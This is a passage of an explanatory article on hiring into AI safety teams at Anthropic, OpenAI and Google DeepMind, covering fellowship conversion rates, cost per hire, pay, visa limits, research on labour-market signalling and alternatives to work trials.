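OpenAI's budget or hiring plans can now keep a resident who does well from getting a job, so other employers have less reason than before to take a rejection as a sign of weak performance.

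OpenAI has published no results for residents hired on the 2026 terms, so it isn't known whether the rate has fallen. The company may have expected to make fewer offers, or it may just have wanted to avoid a promise it might have to break. Cautious wording doesn't have to mean few jobs, since Anthropic has never guaranteed offers and has still hired over a third of its fellows.

### How many would the labs have hired anyway?

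Even an accurate conversion rate wouldn't show how many participants the lab would have hired without the programme. Anthropic's fellows pass several hours of tests and interviews before they start, so the company might have hired some of them through an ordinary application. Researchers call this a selection effect, meaning a difference in outcomes that arises because the programme admitted stronger people, not because of anything it did.

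The percentage of fellows hired doesn't show how many people the fellowship added to a lab's staff. Suppose that 35 out of 100 fellows join Anthropic. The fellowship added five people if Anthropic would have hired 30 of those 35 anyway, but it added 30 if Anthropic would have hired only five of them.

Hehir attributed the high success rate of residents at OpenAI to a "robust interview process" and careful matching with teams, both of which come before the residency starts. This suggests that selection matters. Residents may still improve a lot during the six months, but they are already much stronger than the average applicant when they start.

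The selection effect is probably smaller for people with unusual backgrounds. A physicist who has never worked on machine learning might struggle to get an interview for a permanent research job, so if Anthropic hires one after a fellowship, the fellowship probably made the difference. Someone who already has three good safety papers might have been hired anyway. Anthropic mentions successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, but it doesn't publish hiring rates by background. Those rates would be fairly easy to compile and would help applicants much more than one overall percentage.

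### Comparing people on either side of the admission line

To measure the programme's effect, we could compare applicants who scored just above the admission line with those who scored just below it. Comparing fellows with all the rejected applicants wouldn't isolate the effect, because the rejected applicants were weaker on average. Suppose that Anthropic scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 80. Applicants who score 79 and 81 are about equally good, and a typing error in the coding test could decide whether they get in. If 30% of those just above the line work at Anthropic two years later, and 10% of those just below it do, the fellowship raised their chance of a job there by about 20 percentage points.

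Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. A researcher would estimate

chance of joining = a + τ × admitted + b × (score − 80) + c × admitted × (score − 80)

where "admitted" is 1 for fellows and 0 for everyone else. The b and c terms allow for the fact that people with higher scores tend to do better anyway, perhaps at a different rate on each side of the line. What remains is τ, the sudden jump at the line, which is the effect of the fellowship on a borderline applicant.

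A simple comparison needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 10%. Fitting the sloping lines would require more people. Anthropic's first cohort was far too small for this, but several later cohorts combined might be large enough.

The study would also need admission to depend strictly on a score cutoff. If staff choose fellows partly by discussion, or a mentor can bring in a favourite with a low score, applicants just above and below the cutoff may differ in ways the scores don't capture. Some of those who narrowly miss out will also join a similar programme, such as MATS or Constellation's Astra Fellowship, or reapply to Anthropic and get in. The study would then measure how much better Anthropic's fellowship is than the alternatives, and that difference could be close to zero even if having some placement matters a lot. The result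 would also apply only to borderline applicants, so it would be weak evidence about the strongest fellows, who are the most likely to get offers.

A lottery would be simpler. If Anthropic had 40 applicants it couldn't rank and mentors for only 20, it could choose 20 at random and follow both groups. It may already have a rough substitute in applicants who passed every stage but weren't placed because no suitable mentor was free.

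Either study should record whether people work at Anthropic and whether they work in AI safety at all. If the two groups were equally likely to end up in safety work, the fellowship would have changed which organisation employed them without adding anyone to the field.

### What each hire costs

The cost per hire can be roughly estimated from the terms Anthropic advertised in January 2026. A fellow paid $3,850 a week for four months, or about 17 weeks, receives $65,450. Computing and other research costs of $15,000 a month add $60,000, for a total of about $125,000 per fellow. If 35% of fellows join, Anthropic pays for nearly three fellows for every person it hires, so each hire costs about $360,000. The cost would be about $500,000 if 25% joined and $250,000 if 50% did.

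This leaves out benefits, workspace and any fees to Constellation and the outside employer, but the biggest omission is probably mentors' time. If a mentor works 2,000 hours a year, spends four hours a week on each fellow and earns $425,000, the middle of the range that Anthropic offers participants in its new residency, that adds about $14,000 per fellow, or $41,000 per hire. At ten hours a week, it would add about $100,000 per hire. Salary may well understate the value of mentors' time, because a lab short of good supervisors can't easily buy more of it.

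In other respects, $360,000 may be too high. Fellows may not spend their whole research budget, and earlier fellows had a much smaller stipend. In August 2025, Anthropic was offering $2,100 a week, or about $55,000 for a full six months. The 35% figure includes some fellows on those terms.

The estimate also counts the whole fellowship as a recruitment expense, which assumes the research has no value. If Anthropic would have paid $60,000 for an average fellow's research, the remaining cost is about $65,000 per fellow, or $187,000 per hire. If the research is worth the full $125,000, the hires cost nothing extra. The average value is hard to guess because it must vary widely between fellows. One fellow's method became part of Anthropic's safeguards, while others have published nothing so far.

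The selection effect raises the cost again. To find out what it paid for each additional researcher, Anthropic would have to leave out the fellows it would have hired anyway:

cost per additional hire = (cost per fellow − value of the research) ÷ (share who join − share it would have hired anyway)

If the research is worth nothing and 35% of fellows join, the results are:

| Share of fellows Anthropic would have hired anyway | Additional hires per 100 fellows | Cost per additional hire |
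|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | $358,000 |
| 10% | 25 | $502,000 |
| 20% | 15 | $836,000 |
| 30% | 5 | $2.5 million |

The result in the bottom row looks very poor, but a trial can pay for itself without adding many people. If it stops Anthropic from hiring someone who would have needed constant supervision for years, that saving should be counted too. Nobody has published the data needed to estimate it.

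OpenAI's cost per hire is harder to estimate because it has published neither a conversion rate nor a computing budget for residents. Fortune put a resident's pay for the six months at around $105,000. The salary cost per hire would therefore be about $131,000 if 80% of residents stayed, or $210,000 if half did. Residents also do work that their team needs, so OpenAI would have had to pay somebody for much of it anyway. Fortune called the residency a source of "hot talent at cut-rate prices" compared with the signing bonuses of over $100 million that Meta had reportedly offered top OpenAI staff. Those staff were already leading researchers, so their offers are a poor comparison for a newcomer's pay.

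Anthropic's new residency is closer to that end of the market. It pays between $175,000 and $250,000 for six months, so even if Anthropic hired every resident, it would spend at least that much on each hire from a six-month placement, before computing costs. It also offers six-week placements, which would cost roughly $40,000 to $58,000 in pay.

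## What does a trial cost the candidate, and who cannot take one?

Anthropic pays a fellow about $65,000 over four months, roughly half of what a permanent researcher there earns in the same time. Participants may also have to leave a secure job and move to another city. Some people can't take part at all because they have the wrong immigration status or aren't enrolled in a degree.

### Pay compared with a staff salary

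Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, and OpenAI pays its safety fellows the same, according to Scholars World. OpenAI advertised its 2026 residency at $18,300 a month. Google set base pay for doctoral student researchers in autumn 2026 at a yearly rate of $118,000 to $157,000.

Permanent safety researchers mostly earn far more. Anthropic offers $350,000 to $500,000 on its Alignment Science team in San Francisco. OpenAI's ranges vary by team, from $250,000–445,000 in *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) to $380,000–500,000 in *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*. The nearest comparison for Google's students is *Frontier AI Research Scientist, DeepMind*, which has a base salary of $147,000 to about $211,000 but isn't specifically a safety job.

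| Placement | Participant's pay at a yearly rate | Salary of a permanent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellowship, US | $200,200 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic fellowship, UK | £120,120 | £250,000–270,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | $200,200 | $250,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI residency | $219,600 | $250,000–500,000 |
| Google student researcher (doctoral) | $118,000–157,000 | $147,000–211,000 |

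The British figures come from Anthropic's weekly stipend of £2,310 and its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026). Google's gap looks small partly because its figures exclude bonuses and company shares, which may be worth much more to permanent staff.

Equity also widens the gap at Anthropic, because full-time employees receive it and fellows are not its employees. OpenAI lists equity and health insurance for residents, but it uses the same wording for permanent jobs, so it isn't clear how much equity a resident would receive for six months' work.

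Even so, the stipend is generous for a trainee. Fortune reports that a resident's pay puts them in the top 5% of American workers. *Astra Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, lists the pay for Constellation's own safety fellowship as $8,400 a month, about half as much as Anthropic's.

Anthropic seems to recognise that established people won't take a large pay cut for a trial. Its new residency for technical leaders pays the same yearly rate that a permanent alignment researcher earns.

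Most fellows couldn't have gotten a $350,000 job, though, so it is fairer to compare with what they earned before. The table below is based on a 17-week fellowship and excludes tax, benefits and equity.

| Previous salary | Gain or loss during the fellowship | Months of job hunting the gain would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | +$39,300 | 5.9 |
| $120,000 | +$26,200 | 2.6 |
| $200,000 | About zero | 0 |
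| $300,000 | −$32,600 | 0 |

A postdoctoral researcher or a junior programmer could therefore end up with more money even after a few months without work, while a senior engineer at a large technology company would lose money from the first week.

### What the pay doesn't cover

Fellows can't easily keep their old job as a fallback. When it launched its fellowship programme, Anthropic was open to people with other obligations, such as coursework, but expected everyone to spend 40 hours a week on research. Some fellows can take unpaid leave from their employer, but the rest have to resign, with no promise of a job when the fellowship ends.

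A trial can be worth taking on average and still be too risky for a particular person. Suppose someone earning $200,000 has a 35% chance of joining Anthropic on $350,000, the bottom of the range, and will otherwise spend three unpaid months finding another job at their old salary. Success brings in an extra $150,000 in the first year, and failure costs $50,000. The average result is a gain of $20,000 (0.35 × $150,000 − 0.65 × $50,000), but they have a 65% chance of losing $50,000. Someone with savings can take that risk more easily than someone supporting a family on one salary.

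Resigning can also mean giving up equity. Technology companies commonly release an employee's shares over about four years, and an employee who leaves halfway through usually forfeits the rest. On a grant originally worth $400,000, that is $200,000, or three times Anthropic's whole stipend. The loss of seniority is harder to quantify. A manager who becomes a fellow goes back to having their experiments checked every week, and may have to return to their old field at a lower level if no offer comes.

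Whether a participant has to move depends on the programme. OpenAI's residents work in San Francisco and get relocation assistance, according to Opportunity Desk (2025). Its safety fellows can work remotely, though OpenAI prefers Berkeley because the mentors are nearby. Google DeepMind requires students to come to a Google office. A fellow who keeps a home elsewhere and rents a second one for $3,000 a month would spend $12,000 over four months, about 18% of Anthropic's stipend. Working remotely avoids this expense, but fewer people at the lab get to know the fellow, which may reduce the chance of an offer.

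OpenAI's safety fellows may have had only about seven weeks between acceptance and the start date to resign, arrange a visa and move, which is too short for anyone with a three-month notice period.

Google's students take the least risk, because they can return to their degree afterwards.

### Visas and enrolment

Anthropic requires fellows to already have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. It doesn't sponsor visas for them, though it does for many employees. In its advertisement for alignment researchers, Anthropic says it can't get a visa for every role or candidate, but that it keeps an immigration lawyer and will make "every reasonable effort" to get one for anyone it hires. Anthropic probably treats fellows differently because another company employs them.

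So Anthropic could hire a researcher in India who has no right to work in any of those countries, but the researcher couldn't take its fellowship first. The rule excludes people regardless of ability, and it does the most harm to those who most need a trial, since an American interviewer may know little about their university or referees.

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship appears to be more open. The application text that Scholars World reposted lists two American visas, the J-1 for exchange visitors and the F-1 for students, and invites applicants in other situations to explain them. F-1 students can take part through full-time work that counts towards their course, or through the period of work experience allowed in connection with their degree. Their university must approve either option. OpenAI didn't mention visas in its public announcement and referred applicants to the form for eligibility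 details. The reposted terms are consistent with the programme being based in Constellation's workspace, since Constellation also offers visa support to its Astra fellows.

A candidate's visa may allow the fellowship but not the permanent job. Some J-1 visitors must spend two years in their home country before they can get the usual work visa, unless the US government waives the requirement. A fellow subject to this rule could do well at OpenAI and still be unable to start work in San Francisco. F-1 students who use some of their work experience allowance on a fellowship have less left for a permanent job, which gives the employer less time to obtain a longer visa.

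Google's main restriction is that its student researchers must be studying for a degree, which excludes recent graduates and working engineers who want to move into safety. Google also requires students in its American programme to stay in the United States throughout, and prefers those at American universities.

OpenAI's residency has had nearly the opposite rule, since its manager turned away people who wanted to stay enrolled at university. So a doctoral student could try research at Google while staying enrolled, but would have had to leave university to join OpenAI's residency.

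### Does a long trial make work too insecure?

The best-known objection to long trials comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, many of whom work on AI safety. In *An Incomplete List of Things I Think EAs Probably Shouldn't Do*, Rockwell (2023) objected to trials that require candidates to leave their jobs. Rockwell explained in the comments that the main worry was trials of one to three months, which are too long to fit into a holiday and too short to provide any security. Rockwell expected these trials to discourage employed people from applying, leaving employers with fewer skilled candidates, and to create a "culture of precarity" around jobs that people care deeply about.

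The first of these effects should worry the labs, because the safety teams that MATS interviewed in 2024 most wanted to hire experienced people who could run experiments quickly, and those people usually have good jobs already. A lab that hired only from its own fellowship would rarely get to consider them. The harm is smaller if the lab also hires through ordinary applications.

Several people defended trials in the replies to Rockwell. Elizabeth had a friend who was "badly burned" by one, but expected that without trials employers would rely more on unpaid work and on references from people they know. Adrià Garriga Alonso argued that paid trials help good candidates who didn't attend an elite university, and noted that many job seekers have no job to leave. Will Bradshaw was uneasy about trials lasting months but thought them not very different from American probation. That comparison understates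 the risk of a fellowship at Anthropic, because most fellows leave, whereas employees normally stay after probation.

Another commenter, ben.smith, supported trials on two conditions. The pay should be within about 20% of what the job would pay, and the trial should probably last no more than 40 hours. Anthropic's fellowship meets neither condition, since it pays at least 43% less than a permanent alignment job and takes about 680 hours.

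However, those conditions suit a trial whose only purpose is to fill a vacancy. The labs' programmes also give participants training and, in the safety fellowships, a chance to publish. Defenders can argue that a participant who is well paid and finishes with a good paper is better placed even if the lab doesn't hire them. On this view, a four-month fellowship may be better than a one-month trial, because someone who has to quit a job for either one has time to finish something in the fellowship.

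This is convincing for a newcomer who publishes. A physicist who leaves with $65,000, a safety paper and a reference from an Anthropic researcher has three things they lacked before. Anthropic says it has helped many fellows find full-time safety work elsewhere but gives no number, so it isn't clear how many of the fellows it didn't hire are still looking for work.

The case for taking a trial is less convincing for fellows who finish without publishing anything, and for OpenAI's residents, whose work is often confidential. A resident who isn't kept on has had better pay and closer contact with the lab than a fellow, but may have nothing to show another employer. Experienced safety researchers also gain little from one more paper and have the most salary to lose.

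### What leaving without an offer signals

Other employers may also hold the result of a trial against the participant. Greenwald (1986) argued in *Adverse Selection in the Labour Market* that a worker's current employer knows their ability better than outsiders do and tries hardest to keep its best people. Workers who change jobs are therefore less able on average, so outside firms offer them lower wages, even though some are excellent.

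Gibbons and Katz (1991), in *Layoffs and Lemons*, tested a related idea on American white-collar workers who had lost their jobs. A plant closure shouldn't reflect badly on anyone's ability, because everyone loses their job, but when a firm chooses whom to lay off, other employers may suspect that it chose the weakest workers. The two groups had earned similar wages before losing their jobs, but wages fell by 5.5 percentage points more for workers who were laid off than for those whose plants closed. The laid-off workers were also out of work for about 25% longer, though Gibbons and Katz attribute only part of that to suspicion about ability. In an earlier version of the paper, Gibbons and Katz (1989) found the pattern much stronger where employers could choose whom to lay off.

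The result doesn't hold for everyone. With more years of data, Hu and Taber found in *Layoffs, Lemons, Race, and Gender* (2005) that white men lost more from layoffs than from plant closings, but white women, Black women and Black men lost more from plant closings. Losing a permanent job also differs from reaching the planned end of a fellowship, so the 5.5 points can't be applied directly to fellows.

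How bad a sign it is to finish a trial without an offer depends mainly on how free the lab was to make one. Suppose that half of 100 participants would do well in a similar job elsewhere.

| What the lab does | Offers to people who would do well | Other offers | Share of those without offers who would do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no offers, as a rule | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Fills its only 10 vacancies | 10 | 0 | 44% |
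| Makes 35 offers | 30 | 5 | 31% |
| Makes an offer to everyone it rates highly | 45 | 10 | 11% |

Google's student researchers are in the first row, and residents whom OpenAI doesn't keep because of "business needs" are close to the second. The situation in the last row would be the most damaging, because when a programme keeps almost everyone who does well, the few who leave look weak.

A participant can still be better off for having taken part, because getting in is evidence that they would do well. If only 20% of applicants would do well, then even the passed-over fellows in the third row, at 31%, are more likely to do well than the average applicant.

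The penalty should also be smaller when the lab turned someone down for poor fit. Gibbons and Katz note that if a firm has learned only how well a worker suits that firm, the information is irrelevant to the next employer. A mentor who wanted a faster coder may reject someone who would do well in a more theoretical group.

Greenwald's argument also depends on outsiders knowing less than the current employer, and a fellow can narrow that gap. Other labs can read the fellow's paper and, because the field is small, can often call the mentor. Hearing that the mentor would have hired the fellow but had no vacancy removes most of the doubt, though a hesitant answer may hurt the fellow more than the missing offer did.

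## How do candidates without a trial get hired?

People who can't take a trial can still apply for an advertised job without having worked with the team first (an open application). The best-documented example at a lab is the hiring round that Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team opened in July 2026, because Farquhar and Shah told applicants what to expect at each step.

### A hiring round at Google DeepMind

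Applicants send a CV, and the team strongly encourages them to add a note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they want the job. Farquhar and Shah ask for blunt language and real reasons, without "jargon and empty phrases". The note matters most for people whose previous jobs had nothing to do with extreme risks from AI, because the team finds it hard to tell from a CV whether they share its concerns. A language model can also write bluntly, so the note is probably most persuasive when the CV supports it.

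Those who pass this stage have a short screening interview, which the team designed so that heavy practice wouldn't help. It has none of the algorithm puzzles that software companies often set. A fairly small number of candidates then have about four remote interviews on a range of topics. They can use coding agents as much as they like in the engineering interviews, and Farquhar and Shah expect most people who don't use them to fail. A very small number reach the last stage, a set of interviews to match them with a team. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

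If each interview lasts about an hour, the company sees a successful candidate for perhaps six or seven hours, or about 1% of the working time in a four-month fellowship. Two of the qualities it most wants, agency (getting things done without being told) and teamwork, are hard to see in an interview, so much of the evidence has to come from the candidate's past work.

Farquhar and Shah also described how they think their team differs from its counterparts at Anthropic and OpenAI. For example, it prefers producing evidence to advocating, and it concentrates on AI systems much more capable than today's. They published this to attract people who like the approach, but outsiders can also learn from the blog post some of what a student researcher would pick up from colleagues.

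### Applying to Anthropic and OpenAI

In its advertisement for the Alignment Science team, Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience, some involvement in empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety research, but no formal credentials. Applicants list the teams that interest them, and Anthropic stops considering an application if none of those teams is hiring. An applicant who lists only one team could therefore be rejected for reasons unrelated to ability.

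Anthropic doesn't list the interview stages for that job. The nearest account is *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, a guide for software engineers from interviewing.io, which spoke to Anthropic engineers in 2026. Because interviewing.io sells interview preparation, it benefits if the process looks daunting.

| | Google DeepMind safety team | Anthropic software engineers | OpenAI, most roles |
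|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Short screening interview | 30-minute recruiter call | Call with a recruiter or hiring manager |
| Skills test | Part of the main interviews | 60–90 minutes of coding | One or more, such as paired coding or a take-home project |
| Main interviews | About four | 4–5 hours | 4–6 hours with 4–6 people |
| Team matching | At the end | At the end | Not mentioned |
| Time taken | At least a couple of months | Not stated | About a week's wait after each stage |

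The OpenAI column comes from OpenAI's *Interview guide*, which says the process varies. OpenAI may also ask for references after the final interviews. These can confirm or overturn a decision, but they come too late to help a candidate get an interview.

An engineer applying for a permanent job at Anthropic spends five and a half to seven hours on calls, tests and interviews, according to interviewing.io. Applicants for the 2025 fellowship spent somewhat longer, but a whole fellowship application took far less of the interviewers' time than an engineer's final round alone does. Anthropic can know less about fellows when it accepts them because it will learn more during the fellowship.

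Every candidate at Anthropic also has a culture interview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a more general question about trading revenue for safety. Candidates can rehearse an answer, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews. Faking an interest in safety through four months of research meetings would be much harder, so a lab has good reason to trust a fellow's interest more than a stranger's.

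Rejected applicants get very little feedback, while a fellow whose experiment is badly designed hears about it within a week. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company gives no feedback on CVs or interviews and asks people to wait 12 months before reapplying unless their experience or skills have materially changed.

### Experienced engineers compete with the lab's own staff

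Experienced engineers and junior researchers face different competition. MATS found that the leading AI companies treat safety research and its implementation as separate jobs. Researchers test new ideas, and implementation engineers build the successful ones into products. The engineers must make sure that a change that reduces harmful answers doesn't make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Implementation requires years of software experience, and nobody can study it properly from outside a lab.

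The people MATS interviewed said that labs fill these implementation jobs largely from their own engineers, who already know the company's systems and standards. Internal candidates have in effect had the longest trial, since colleagues may have worked with them for years. The main obstacle for an outside engineer who wants this kind of job is therefore internal candidates rather than fellowships, since a fellow who has spent four months with public tools is at much the same disadvantage.

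Labs do advertise some of this work to outsiders. In 2025, Anthropic was recruiting machine learning experts at several levels of seniority for its Safeguards team, which builds the filters that check conversations with its most capable models for dangerous content. It wrote "No specific safety experience needed". The team's leader, who posted the advertisement, had joined a few weeks earlier from a similar job at Google DeepMind. OpenAI likewise doesn't require a background in safety for its agent safety job, which includes turning real failures by AI agents into training data that prevents similar ones.

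These advertisements suggest that the labs can't find everyone they need among their own staff, though they don't show who got the jobs. They don't contradict MATS, which reported a tendency and gave no numbers.

An engineer without a safety background still needs a strong record in another area. For the agent safety job, OpenAI wants people who have done well in research engineering, machine learning or quantitative research and can run a loosely defined project from start to finish. Its *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* role involves studying whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Applicants don't need experience with that exact topic, but they should have trained, evaluated or debugged large models and be able to work very independently.

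Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and have as much influence as researchers. About half of its technical staff had no previous machine learning experience. That figure covers the whole company, not just its safety teams, but it shows that Anthropic hires people from other fields. An outside engineer could also join a product team and try to move to safety later. MATS's finding suggests this can work, though the engineer risks spending years on other work if no safety role opens.

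### Junior researchers compete with people the team knows

A junior researcher has less of a track record and often competes with people whose work the team has already seen. Anthropic alone has had more than 200 fellows, and MATS and Astra produce further candidates with references from well-known researchers. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that such programmes supplied most of its Alignment Science team's recruits. If that is still true, applicants who haven't been through one get less than half of that team's openings.

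A contact can also help with the formal process. According to interviewing.io, Anthropic may let a software engineer skip the coding test if someone at the company refers them. If safety teams do the same, a former fellow could skip a test that eliminates many applicants without contacts.

AI labs sometimes hire junior researchers without a trial. Google DeepMind seems to have hired Erik Jenner and Joshua Engels this way after their doctorates, but a doctorate takes far longer than a fellowship.

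### What employers and career changers report

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports fairly encouraging answers from the 38 leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed. Several said that a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a short course or fellowship to learn enough about AI for a job in the field, though not for technical AI research. The leaders struggled most to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who understand AI. None of these is a research profile, so the encouraging answers apply least to the jobs that fellowships lead to.

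BlueDot heard from more than 10 hiring managers that a strong record on similar projects in another field can make up for a lack of experience in AI safety, as long as the person has thought seriously about the risks. These managers worked at organisations with fewer than 50 staff that can't match the pay at big technology companies, so they may have to be more flexible than the big labs. BlueDot also writes that employers see its free course as a strong sign of motivation, though it has an interest in believing this.

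Career changers gave a bleaker account. In an interview study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, 18 professionals described their efforts to enter AI safety. They had about 15 years' experience on average, in fields such as law, government, technology and operations. One went through eight stages, including a work trial and eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team. That process took eight months, compared with a couple of months at Google DeepMind. Nine of the 18 didn't know which achievements employers were looking for, and seven no longer felt that continuing to try was sustainable.

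Most of the 18 came forward after reading an earlier article about problems with hiring in AI safety, which probably attracted people who were having trouble. Many also wanted operations or policy jobs at nonprofits, where a lab's coding interviews would be irrelevant. Still, their account helps explain how employers can complain of a shortage while good applicants complain of rejection. Employers say they value experience from other fields, but three organisations admitted they had difficulty judging it. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested whether applicants knew the community, such as which events they had attended.

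One organisation found that some candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in its work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Trials can therefore help outsiders who get far enough to take one.

### Substitutes for a lab trial

Leaders told 80,000 Hours that applicants should publish their work, but Ben West, who hires generalists, doubted this advice in a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026). West thought applicants should "clearly demonstrate success" in whatever they want to be hired for, which usually isn't writing. Researchers can do this by publishing, since papers are part of their job. The best substitute for a lab trial depends on what the lab still needs to learn about the candidate.

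A paper co-authored with a researcher at the lab is probably the closest substitute for a work trial. The paper shows that the candidate can finish a project, and the co-author can tell colleagues how much of it was the candidate's own work. If the co-author was only distantly involved, though, the candidate gets a famous name on the paper but not a useful reference. These collaborations are also scarce, because lab researchers can advise only so many people.

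A reference from MATS or Astra is easier to get, though both programmes are selective. Ryan Kidd of MATS said on Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety* that 275 mentors applied for one summer programme and that MATS, with help from about 30 advisers, rejected about 80% of them. This screening makes the references more valuable, because a hiring team is likely to know the mentor or someone who has judged the mentor's work. Kidd also said that MATS picks the strongest applicants rather than those it could help most, so selection probably explains part of its alumni's success.

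These programmes can also serve as work trials for employers other than the labs. Constellation expects many Astra fellows to join participating organisations, according to its *Astra Fellowship* page. Michael Chen worked with METR during the programme and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Aryan Bhatt worked with a mentor from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and now runs a team there. A few years at METR or Redwood could make someone a strong applicant to Anthropic or OpenAI.

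Open-source work shows more about a candidate's engineering ability. Anthropic tells applicants to put it at the top of their CVs, along with interesting independent research and thoughtful blog posts. A contributor to a large project has to understand other people's code, propose changes and respond to reviewers, often in public. Organisations told MATS they wanted fellows to practise this, because fellows often lack experience with large shared codebases. Now that AI agents can write much of the code, the discussion around a change may be better evidence of the contributor's judgement than the change itself. Open-source work shows little about whether a candidate can choose a good research question.

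Short paid trials at other organisations are the least useful substitute unless they lead to a job. For example, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gives candidates a paid task of 5 to 10 hours, and staff grade it without knowing whose it is, according to its *Our Hiring Process*. Blind grading is fair to outsiders because a grader can't favour a friend. But the employer doesn't normally share the grade, so a candidate who narrowly misses the job has nothing from the trial to show a lab.

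### How much a first public evaluation can help

*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014) measures what happens when other employers can see one employer's verdict on a worker. Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work, and then tracked what other employers did.

The theory behind the experiment is that hiring a newcomer produces information about their ability. If that information is public, the worker gets better pay and other employers learn whom to hire, but the first employer bears the cost. The newcomer would be willing to pay for the chance but usually can't, so employers hire too few newcomers. In Lazear's argument for hiring risky workers, this problem doesn't arise because the first employer keeps an advantage over its rivals.

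In an earlier draft, Pallais (2013) describes how she invited data-entry workers who charged $3 an hour or less to apply for a job of up to 10 hours, copying census records into a spreadsheet. Of the 3,767 who applied, she randomly chose 952 to hire and left the other 2,815 as a comparison group. Everyone who did the work received a public rating from one to five. Half of those she hired could get only a bland comment ("It was a pleasure working with" them). Those in the other half who scored at least four could get a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy, punctuality and ability to follow instructions.

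Among workers with no previous jobs on the site, 30% of those hired and given a bland comment found work in the next two months, compared with only 12% of the comparison group. Their average earnings were about $27, compared with about $10 in the comparison group. The bland comment made no significant difference to people who had already worked on the site. A detailed comment did help them, and those who got one earned $187 on average, compared with $101 for those who got a bland one.

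The timing suggests that the evaluation mattered more than the job. Other employers could see that someone had been hired as soon as the work began, but the ratings didn't appear until 9 to 11 days later. The newly hired workers did no better than the comparison group in the week when only the hiring was visible, but did better in the week after the ratings appeared. The job also can't have taught them much, since it was only ten hours of copying records.

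Among workers with good ratings, those whose detailed comments revealed a missed deadline earned about $35 less over two months than similar workers whose lateness wasn't revealed. Revealing that someone had met the deadline raised earnings by about $24.

A lab's research fellowship differs from this experiment in almost every way, so we can't assume the effects would be the same size. The experiment does support the idea that a first evaluation helps people without a track record most, and that other employers have to be able to see it. They can see a fellow's paper or a mentor's frank reference, but not a confidential project or a grade in another employer's files. The standard mentor evaluations that organisations suggested to MATS would be most like the experiment's detailed comments, and they would presumably hurt some fellows too.

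The theory also suggests that labs will offer fewer trials than would be best for the field, because a rival can hire a fellow once the fellow's paper is out. This gives charities a reason to fund programmes like MATS, which can justify their cost without hiring their own alumni.

### Do trials close the door to outsiders?

The main worry about trials is that labs will fill their posts with fellows and leave none for other candidates. Pallais found little sign of this on oDesk. The workers she had hired went on to do about 1,010 extra hours a week together, and she estimated that total hours on the site rose by about 950, so few hours were taken from others. However, she estimated the rise in total hours by comparing more and less affected kinds of work, not from the random assignment. The result may also not apply to labs, which need a budget and a manager to hire an extra person, while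 employers on oDesk can do so easily.

No lab seems to publish the share of its safety hires that come through each route, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab without a fellowship has 20 openings. It fills 5 with people who would have been fellows if it had run a programme, and 15 with other candidates. Now suppose it starts a fellowship and hires 8 of the fellows.

| Extra posts created for fellows | Total hires | Fellows hired | Jobs left for everyone else | Change for everyone else |
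|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 | 12 | −3 |
| 3 | 23 | 8 | 15 | 0 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 | 20 | +5 |

If the fellows fill eight existing posts, other candidates lose only three jobs, because similar people would have filled the other five anyway. If the lab instead creates a new post for each fellow, other candidates gain five jobs, because some of their strongest competitors no longer apply for the original 20.

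Publishing the share of hires by route wouldn't settle the question. A lab that hired 20 people, 8 of them fellows, might have planned 20 openings from the start, as in the first row. Or it might have planned 12 and added 8 when it saw how good the fellows were. In that case, if a quarter of the 12 openings would have gone to would-be fellows without the fellowship, everyone else would have got 9 jobs instead of the 12 they did get. The same published figure of 40% could therefore mean that outsiders lost three jobs or gained three. To show which happened, a lab would have to disclose how many hires it had planned before each cohort began.

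Some of each seems likely. Where a shortage of supervisors or a fixed headcount limits hiring, a fellow who gets a job takes a place someone else could have had. But a team growing as fast as Anthropic's Alignment Science team can probably find room for an unusually good fellow. Some fellows also become managers and can then supervise new staff. Kidd told Haimes that MATS looks for people who can quickly become research leads. The example leaves out any jobs that fellows later create.

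The worry that candidates without a trial are shut out seems exaggerated for experienced engineers, since they compete mainly with a lab's existing staff and some job advertisements explicitly invite people from outside AI safety. The worry is more justified for junior researchers, though they can apply for the fellowships themselves. Most juniors now face the decisive selection when they apply for a fellowship, rather than when they apply for a job. This does little harm to those who are free to take a four-month placement, but it does great harm to equally good researchers who can't take one because of their visa, job or family.
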